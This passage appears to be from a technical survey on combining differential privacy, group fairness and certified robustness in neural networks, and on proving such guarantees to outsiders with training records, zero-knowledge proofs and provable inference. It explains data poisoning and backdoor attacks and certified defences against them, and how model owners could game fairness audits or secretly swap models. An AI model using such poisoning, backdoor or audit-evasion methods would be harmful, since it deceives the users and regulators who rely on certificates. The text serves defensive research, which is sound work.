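A hospital that trains a model on patients' scans may want to protect the patients' privacy, produce diagnoses that don't change when a new scan is slightly noisy, and serve different groups of patients equally well. Some of these guarantees combine automatically. For example, a privately trained network can classify several noisy copies of each input and take a vote without weakening the privacy guarantee. A Lipschitz network's robustness certificates also hold whatever parameters private training produces.

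The combined model may still be inaccurate, however, and private training does not reduce accuracy equally for everyone.

### The underrepresented digit

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They kept only 500 of the 5,851 training images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. They then trained a small network with and without the two steps that make gradient descent private, clipping and noise. The full private version had an ε of 6.23. (The true value is slightly higher, because they calculated it for the original number of images.)

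| Training | Accuracy on 8 (%) | Accuracy on 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 | 99 |
| Clipping only | 93 | – |
| Noise only | 93 | – |
| Clipping and noise | 77 | 98 |

If accuracy on the other common digits changes as it does on the 2, average accuracy falls by only about three points, which hides the 20-point loss on the 8.

Neither clipping nor noise does this much damage alone. A batch of 256 images contains two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. Clipping limits each image's gradient to length 1, so the 8s together can move the sum by two or three units, and the 2s by about 28. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, which has little effect on the 2s' contribution but a large effect on the 8s'. Without clipping, the network's larger errors on the 8s would produce longer gradients, which would make up for the small number of images. Without noise,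 many small pushes in the same direction would add up. With both, the average gradient for the 8s was still 110 units long after 60 passes through the data, and clipping removed more than 99% of that length.

Larger batches narrowed the gap but weakened the privacy guarantee. Longer training did not help. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and in a tweet classifier trained on 60,000 examples in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Group size doesn't explain everything, though, since a private species classifier did well on reptiles despite having relatively few pictures of them.

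### How general the unequal loss is

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which each image consists of one informative patch and one patch of noise. Its upper bound on a group's test loss includes a privacy term that is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. All else equal, this term is 50 times as large for a group with 1% of the data as for one with 50%. The lower bound on the expected loss has a similar term. Groups with weaker distinguishing features also fare worse.

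Theory and experiment both suggest that a group needs enough examples. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) relates the trade-off to the sizes and frequencies of subgroups without assuming a particular type of model. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) privately fine-tunes large models pre-trained on public images. The gaps between groups were comparable to those of non-private models of similar accuracy, but according to the paper, this may require a minimum subgroup size. Xu and Chen add that public pre-training helps less when the public and private images have different features.

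Poor tuning can make the gap larger. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) finds that settings chosen for ordinary training can work badly for private training. In one set of its results on celebrity faces, private models with higher overall accuracy tended to have smaller gaps. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that private fine-tuning of language models can increase bias against protected groups, by an amount that depends on both the dataset and ε.

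The unequal loss is therefore common with present methods, but its size depends on the data, the starting model and the tuning.

### When fairness must be certain

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) stated in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that, in some cases, no differentially private algorithm can guarantee exactly equal error rates for two groups, even with access to the whole population instead of a sample. Agarwal showed in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* that the proof is wrong because the classifier that was supposed to be unfair satisfies the fairness condition. Agarwal then proved the stronger theorem that if a differentially private algorithm with δ = 0 is certain to return an approximately fair classifier, it can return only constant classifiers.

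The proof starts with a classifier h that the algorithm returns with nonzero probability for some population. With δ = 0, a small change to the data can divide that probability by at most e^ε, so it can't reduce it to zero. A chain of small changes leads from this population to any other, so the algorithm returns h with nonzero probability for every population.

If h is not constant, it rejects some person in one group and approves some person in the other. A population could exist in which nearly everyone in the first group looks like the rejected person and would repay a loan, while nearly everyone in the second looks like the approved person and would not. For this population, h is extremely unfair, yet the algorithm might return it.

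Allowing a small probability of failure avoids the theorem, but allowing approximate fairness doesn't, because h is about as unfair as a classifier can be in that population. Suppose an algorithm with ε = 1 returns h half the time for one dataset of 100 records. If someone replaces all 100 records, privacy requires the algorithm to return h with probability at least ½ · e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The theorem rules out only a guarantee with no exceptions, and a fairness test with α = 0.05 permits a far higher probability of failure than this. Cummings and colleagues give an efficient private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability.

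The theorem also doesn't apply when δ is above zero, because an outcome can then be possible for one dataset and impossible for its neighbour. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that combine differential privacy with approximately equal error rates. The trade-offs can be milder if the model is allowed to use group membership when it makes predictions.

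Even without a privacy requirement, a learner that sees only a finite sample can't be certain that a non-constant classifier is fair, because the sample could, with some tiny probability, have come from a population in which that classifier is unfair. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that for some populations, requiring exactly equal approval rates among deserving members of both groups is enough to prevent any classifier from being more accurate than a constant one.

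Individual fairness, in the sense of ignoring a sensitive attribute, does not conflict with privacy, because a developer can leave out the attribute and train the model privately.

### From training records to pixels

*Fairness Through Awareness* observes that differential privacy is a Lipschitz condition applied to datasets instead of images or people. If each differing record counts as a distance of ε, the output distributions for two datasets may differ by at most the distance between the datasets. Limiting a record's influence protects its owner's privacy and also limits what an attacker can achieve by corrupting the record, which is known as data poisoning.

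Suppose private training on clean data produces a model that mislabels a certain image in 1% of runs. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who adds one record can raise that rate to at most 7.4%, and one who adds two records can raise it to at most 55%. With three records, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the attacker. With ε = 0.1, the attacker would need 20 records to reach 7.4%. The usual values of ε therefore give little protection against poisoning. The limit also applies to the error rate across training runs, so it can't show that a particular trained model is correct. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) describes such guarantees as statistical and restricted to some limited settings.

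PixelDP, which Lécuyer and colleagues introduced in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), applies the definition of differential privacy to the pixels of one image instead of the records of a dataset. A layer in the network adds enough random noise that the scores satisfy the (ε, δ) condition for any two images within a chosen distance of each other. The classifier runs the network many times and returns the label with the highest average score.

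*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why a clear lead then implies robustness. For scores between 0 and 1, the limit on probabilities also applies to averages, so a permitted change to the image can raise an average score s to at most e^ε · s + δ and lower it to no less than (s − δ)/e^ε. If ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and the top two labels have average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, then after any permitted change the first is at least 0.48 and the second at most 0.34, so the label stays the same. With ε = 1, the limits would be 0.29 and 0.55, so the label could not be certified.

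PixelDP's certificate can be wrong with a small probability α, as can the certificates of Cohen and colleagues, who later improved on its radius. PixelDP's ε applies to pixels, so it gives the people in the training data no privacy.

One certificate can cover both the noise added during private training and the noise added at prediction time. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats private training and noise at prediction time as a single randomised procedure and derives certificates for the whole. These certificates address backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a pattern in some training records and later adds it to an input to trigger a wrong answer. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses robustness certificates to protect users' privacy at prediction time. If every input within a certain radius gets the same label,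 someone who sees only the label can't tell which of those inputs the user submitted.

### Seventy votes to thirty

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) protects against poisoning without adding noise. The method divides the training data into k parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each part and returns the label with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part using only the record's contents, so adding or removing a record affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

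Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30. In the worst case, each added or removed record moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so 20 of them tie the vote at 50 to 50. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label with the lower number. If that label is the winner, adding or removing up to 20 records cannot change the answer. Otherwise the certificate covers 19. Altering an existing record counts as removing it and adding another, which may land in a different part, so a certificate for 20 changes covers 10 altered records.

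This certificate has no failure probability and applies to the models actually in use. It requires completely reproducible training, so Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part and fix the random numbers. The method does not provide differential privacy, because a single record can decide a close vote, and the answer then reveals whether that record was in the training data.

The number of corrupted records that the method tolerates depends heavily on the task. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi certified the predicted label against more than 500 added or removed training images on MNIST, 20 on a traffic-sign dataset and nine on CIFAR-10. Splitting the training data into more parts gives more votes but leaves each model with less data, and a model needs many more examples to recognise photographs than digits. If an attacker can change only labels, each model can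 still learn from all the images without their labels. A variant that does this tolerates over 300 changed labels for half of the CIFAR-10 test images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains better certificates by letting each record contribute to several models in a planned way. Further gains may be limited, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes, in a still unproved conjecture, that if a task requires n clean examples, a dataset of N can tolerate only about N/n corrupted ones. Splitting the data into N/n parts already comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible.

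### Privacy with robustness

Experiments with several formal guarantees usually stop at two. *Landseer* (2026) notes that existing techniques for combining defences handle only two at a time.

The most informative results on combining privacy and robustness come from *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ghomi and colleagues, 2023). Smoothing requires training on noisy images, but several noisy copies of a patient's scan could multiply that patient's influence on the model. The paper's method, DP-CERT, averages the gradients of an image and its copies before clipping, so they count as one record and the privacy guarantee stays the same.

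The table gives percentages of test images, with certified accuracy measured at r = 0.25. Both private methods have ε = 3. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10, the network was pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Training | MNIST, standard | MNIST, certified | Fashion-MNIST, standard | Fashion-MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
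| Ordinary | 99.1 | 83.6 | 89.3 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 9.5 |
| Private only | 98.1 | 88.3 | 85.9 | 53.2 | 89.7 | 3.3 |
| DP-CERT | 98.1 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 87.9 | 44.3 |

On CIFAR-10, private training lowered standard accuracy by five percentage points, and preparing the network for smoothing lowered it by another two. Wu and colleagues measured standard accuracy without smoothing, so the smoothed classifier may be less accurate. The 9.5% for ordinary training is about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer, because ordinary training had not prepared the network for so much noise.

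The comparison doesn't include a network trained for smoothing without privacy, so it doesn't show how much privacy lowers certified accuracy. As a rough guide, LipNeXt trained without privacy or generated images has a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 15 percentage points higher than DP-CERT's, even at a slightly larger radius, but the two methods differ in many ways besides privacy.

Xu and Chen's analysis suggests that private training makes networks more vulnerable to attacks because the noise leaves them with features unrelated to the classes. However, private training does not always harm robustness, even with existing methods. On MNIST, private training alone raised certified accuracy from 83.6% to 88.3%.

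### Privacy with group fairness

*FairDP* (Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2023) addresses the shortage of rare examples in each batch. At every step, it trains a separate copy of the model on each group, with separate clipping and noise, and averages the copies. Because no record belongs to more than one group, privacy losses don't accumulate across groups.

The same noise gives a fairness bound. It makes the weights of the last layer random, so every applicant has some chance of approval. If all these chances lay between 40% and 60%, the approval rates of two groups could differ by at most 20 percentage points. That would require a lot of noise relative to the weights. With the paper's learning rate of 0.005, ordinary batches and weights kept to a length of at least 0.1, the bound is almost 100 points.

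Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be loose, and they rely mainly on a second one, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to the training data. Unlike a Seldonian test, this reuses the records that trained the model, a shortcut they justify by citing the stability of private training.

On census data with ε = 0.5, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for ordinary training. Across privacy levels from 0.5 to 2, accuracy was about 4% lower on average. The gap was smaller when privacy was stronger, which seems to contradict Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov.

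The two papers measure different things, though. Noise can make a model distinguish less between people, which brings approval rates together but may leave one group with many more errors. The extreme case is the constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction. When Tran and colleagues tightened the limit on the weights from 1 to 0.25, the gap fell from 2.7 points to zero and accuracy fell from 80% to 75%. Predicting a low income for everyone would also leave no gap, and would be right about 76% of the time. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes a method that aims to spread the accuracy loss evenly, but in this experiment the method had a gap of 10 points, more than ordinary training.

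*Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) extends this combination to tasks with more than two classes and bounds how much the noise in private training can disturb the fairness condition.

### All three together

No theorem described here rules out a model with all three guarantees, as long as the fairness guarantee allows a small probability of failure. A developer could train a Lipschitz network privately and release it only if it passes a group-fairness test on separate records. The test result would reveal a little about those records, so the test would need its own noise.

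That noise can be small. If each of 10,000 test records can change the measured average by at most 1/10,000, typical noise of 0.001 is enough for ε = 0.1. This is much smaller than the statistical margin of 0.012 in the earlier example with 10,000 records. The privacy losses from training and testing aren't added together, because no record is used for both.

The main drawback of a model with several guarantees would therefore be lower accuracy, especially for small groups, which have the least data. How accurate such a model could be is an open question.

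## Proving to outsiders that a model has the guarantee

A hospital that trains a model privately knows that it clipped the gradients and added the noise, but its patients have only the hospital's word for it. Some guarantees don't require that trust, because anyone with the parameters can check them again. An outsider can measure how far each matrix in a Lipschitz network stretches distances, multiply the results and recompute every certified radius. For a network with an output rule like HardNet's, it is enough to confirm that the last layer applies the right formula, whatever the earlier layers compute. (These checks are about exact arithmetic. As *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* points out, a network run in floating point is not a Lipschitz function at all, since rounding makes its output jump.)

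Nobody can verify differential privacy from a model's parameters, and audits can't prove it either, so an outsider needs evidence about the training run. Many owners also keep their parameters secret, which rules out even the simple checks unless the owner can prove a statement about the parameters without revealing them.

### A record of the training run

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced the idea of a "Proof-of-Training-Data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. It is any procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier of which data produced a set of parameters. The most thorough procedure proves every training step cryptographically, but this is slow. One such system needs just under a second per update for a network of only 10 million parameters, according to Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*. Their own method, published in September 2026,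 records every step but repeats only about 1% of them. A recording program runs alongside the training and does the following for each update:

1. It records short fingerprints of the parameters, the optimiser's internal state and the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new parameters and the new state.
3. It computes a random number from these fingerprints and the previous record. In 1% of cases, the number tells it to repeat the update from the same inputs and compare the results.
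4. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once. Each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old record would break the chain.

The trainer can't limit cheating to steps that will escape the check, because the random number depends on results the program has already recorded. If the trainer falsifies k updates and each falsified result has a different fingerprint, the chance that the check catches none of them is 0.99^k, which is 37% for 100 updates and 0.004% for 1,000.

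The proved limit is much weaker for a trainer who edits the parameters without changing their fingerprint or the optimiser's state. Such edits exist because the fingerprint is far smaller than the parameters. Repeating a step exposes such an edit only if it altered the one parameter that the program compares, which is chosen at random from up to two billion. Liu and Sharma searched for harmful edits of this kind in a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report.

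For a language model with two billion parameters, recording added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory use. These increases are small enough for ordinary use, but the verifier has to trust the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own computer, and the people who publish it. In the formal proof, the program's trusted core runs in a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of everything it computes. The working version is faster because it replaces the virtual machine with an obfuscated program, written to be very hard to understand or modify. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate this program. Parts of the recorder also share a Python process with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe the protection against tampering there as "best-effort". The verifier also needs the starting parameters, since a trainer could hide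 undeclared information in them.

### What a privacy proof would need

Training Witnesses certifies which data went into a model. It does not certify that the training was private, because the training step itself enters the record only as a fingerprint. The trainer can keep the code secret, and the verifier learns only that the checked steps used the same code. To prove a guarantee like VaultGemma's from such a record, a developer would have to solve several further problems:

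- **Code.** The developer would have to disclose the training step, or prove that it clips each gradient and adds enough noise.
- **Noise.** The seeds that determine the random numbers are among the recorded inputs, so a trainer could pick convenient ones. They would have to come from a source that the trainer doesn't control. They would also have to stay secret, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it.
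- **Sampling.** The record shows which data entered each batch but not how the trainer chose them, and the privacy proof requires Poisson sampling.
- **Disclosure.** The record lets a verifier check whether a given text was in the training data, which is exactly what differential privacy is meant to hide.

Spot checks are also a poor fit for a guarantee that depends on every step. If a trainer leaves out the noise in one step, an attacker who sees all the updates, as the standard proof assumes, could recognise a training sequence whenever it was in that step's batch. With VaultGemma's sampling, the chance of this is about 1 in 25,000, far above the published δ of about one in nine billion. Yet a spot check that repeats 1% of the steps would miss the omission 99 times out of 100. However, a developer would gain hardly any accuracy from one step without noise, and the same check would almost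 certainly catch a developer who left it out of a thousand steps.

This kind of record suits fairness tests better. A Seldonian test requires records not used in training, and Liu and Sharma's method can show that a given record was absent, but not how many other candidates the developer privately tried on the same test records. A verifier can avoid this problem by supplying fresh records after the developer has finalized the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an owner who knows the audit data beforehand can build a model that passes but behaves very differently on new data.

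### Proving without revealing

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend holds the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

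The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's parameters. Nobody can work out the parameters from the code, and the owner can't later claim that it belongs to different parameters. The owner then proves a statement about the committed parameters.

Confidential-PROFITT uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a decision tree was trained fairly. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), the owner commits to the training data and the tree, then proves that the tree is a valid result of training on that data and that the gap between groups in approval rates or error rates is within a limit. The system checks the finished tree against the data instead of proving each training step, and the check takes less than two minutes.

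Unlike Training Witnesses, Confidential-PROFITT checks every step and doesn't require anyone to trust a program on the trainer's computer. But it works only for decision trees, while Liu and Sharma's method can record almost any training algorithm. Confidential-PROFITT's fairness guarantee also covers only the committed training data, and the commitment doesn't show that the records describe real people.

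### Certificates for secret networks

Researchers have also combined zero-knowledge proofs with the verifiers for finished networks. *FairProof* (2024) certified individual fairness this way, but was practical only for tabular data and small networks of about 100 parameters. Its computing time grows exponentially with the number of units.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which can handle 2.9 million. The owner first runs CROWN, which alpha-beta-CROWN builds on, in the usual way. For every unit, CROWN finds two straight lines that bound the unit's output. Finding good lines can take a long search, but checking them is easy, so the owner proves only that the lines are valid and that the rest of the calculation follows from them.

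For a ReLU, the upper line has to match the function at both ends of the unit's input range. Because a ReLU is convex, a line through those two points can't fall below it in between, so checking two equations is enough for the whole range. For S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, Zhong and colleagues show that checks at four points are enough. They couldn't state which of several cases applies to a unit, because even that would reveal something about the secret parameters.

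On handwritten digits, proving robustness for one image took just under four minutes with ReLUs and about five and a half with S-shaped functions, on a single processor core. Checking the proof took 10 to 14 seconds. CROWN alone needs about half a second, so secrecy makes certification 500 to 700 times slower for the owner. Full secrecy would take even longer, because the program so far uses simpler proof methods that don't fully hide the parameters. Zhong and colleagues expect it to multiply the proving time by a small constant.

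An owner can prove a statement about a larger model if the statement is less detailed. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The proof covers overall fairness, calculated from aggregate statistics, and does not certify the treatment of any particular person. The technique can also handle the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector and is also the layer's Lipschitz constant. The owner of a secret Lipschitz network could therefore use it to prove the network's constant once, for all inputs.

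A patient may want to keep the input secret too. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the owner of a model and the owner of an input run CROWN together without showing each other their data. This takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the model and the connection. However, the method assumes that both sides follow the procedure honestly, and it produces no proof that a third party could check, so a regulator could not rely on it to check a dishonest company.

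### Rounding in zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs normally work with whole numbers, so a program might store 0.731 as 731 and divide by 1,000 later. This loses more precision than the floating-point arithmetic of ordinary verifiers, where rounding errors are already a problem. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier zero-knowledge protocols had overlooked rounding errors and were unsound, so a model's owner could obtain a valid proof of a false certificate.

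Suppose a program that keeps three decimal places adds a thousand terms of −0.0004 to a lead of 0.3. The true result is −0.1, so the label can change. But the program rounds each term to zero, reports a lead of 0.3 and certifies the label. The cryptographic proof is still valid, because it proves that the owner carried out the rounded calculation correctly.

A sound method rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, each term becomes −0.001 and the computed lead is −0.7, so the program doesn't certify the label. This rounding also prevents the program from certifying some stable labels. Azkaban performs interval analysis this way, using algorithms designed for zero-knowledge proofs. It supports both robustness and individual fairness, and its fairness proofs are up to 100 times faster than those of the best earlier protocol.

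PANDA does not have this protection. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it proves robustness only for the rounded calculation, and they rely on experiments to show that rounding does little harm. They tested PANDA only on cases that CROWN had already certified. PANDA certified all of them, but this test could not have revealed a case in which rounding makes PANDA certify more robustness than the model has. They also report that PANDA produces proofs faster than Azkaban and that the proofs are much smaller, but soundness matters more than speed or size for a certificate that outsiders have to rely on.

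### The model that answers

Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that uses a secret model to decide claims. The insurer could have a fair model certified and then decide claims with a more profitable one. A customer sees only whether the insurer approved the claim and would not notice the switch. A certificate therefore gives users little assurance unless the insurer also proves that each decision came from the certified model. The insurer can do this by publishing one commitment to the model and using it in both the proof that the model is fair and the proof for each decision.

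Users of language models face the same uncertainty. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) explains that a service that passes their questions on to a model may secretly use a cheaper one, or an attacker may alter the answers on the way. It presents FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. With FlashProve, the provider commits to a model and can then prove that this model produced a given answer.

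*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Committing to the model takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. For a request of 1,024 tokens, generating the proof takes about nine seconds on one H100 graphics processor. The proof is 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Altogether, proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing it.

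A provider could reduce the computing needed for proofs by proving only some answers. If users chose 1% of the answers at random after receiving them, the proofs would add between 70% and 95% to the provider's computing. However, a provider who rarely switched models would usually escape detection. Providers could instead use hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies the software it runs. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips already support it. Users then have to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of a mathematical proof.

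FlashProve also relies on its software being correct. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol and a slow reference version of the program that checks FlashProve's proofs. Most users would run a faster C++ version, which agreed with the reference version on every test. According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

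A proof from FlashProve shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is right or the model is fair. Showing that also requires a certificate for the same committed parameters. Llama 4 Maverick is about 140,000 times as large as the biggest network in PANDA's tests, and a robustness certificate has to cover every input within the radius, not just the one calculation that produced an answer.

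A guarantee that comes from the model's structure does not need a separate certificate. If the last layer enforces a rule on the output, that layer is part of the calculation that produces every answer, so a proof that the committed model produced an answer also proves that the answer obeys the rule.
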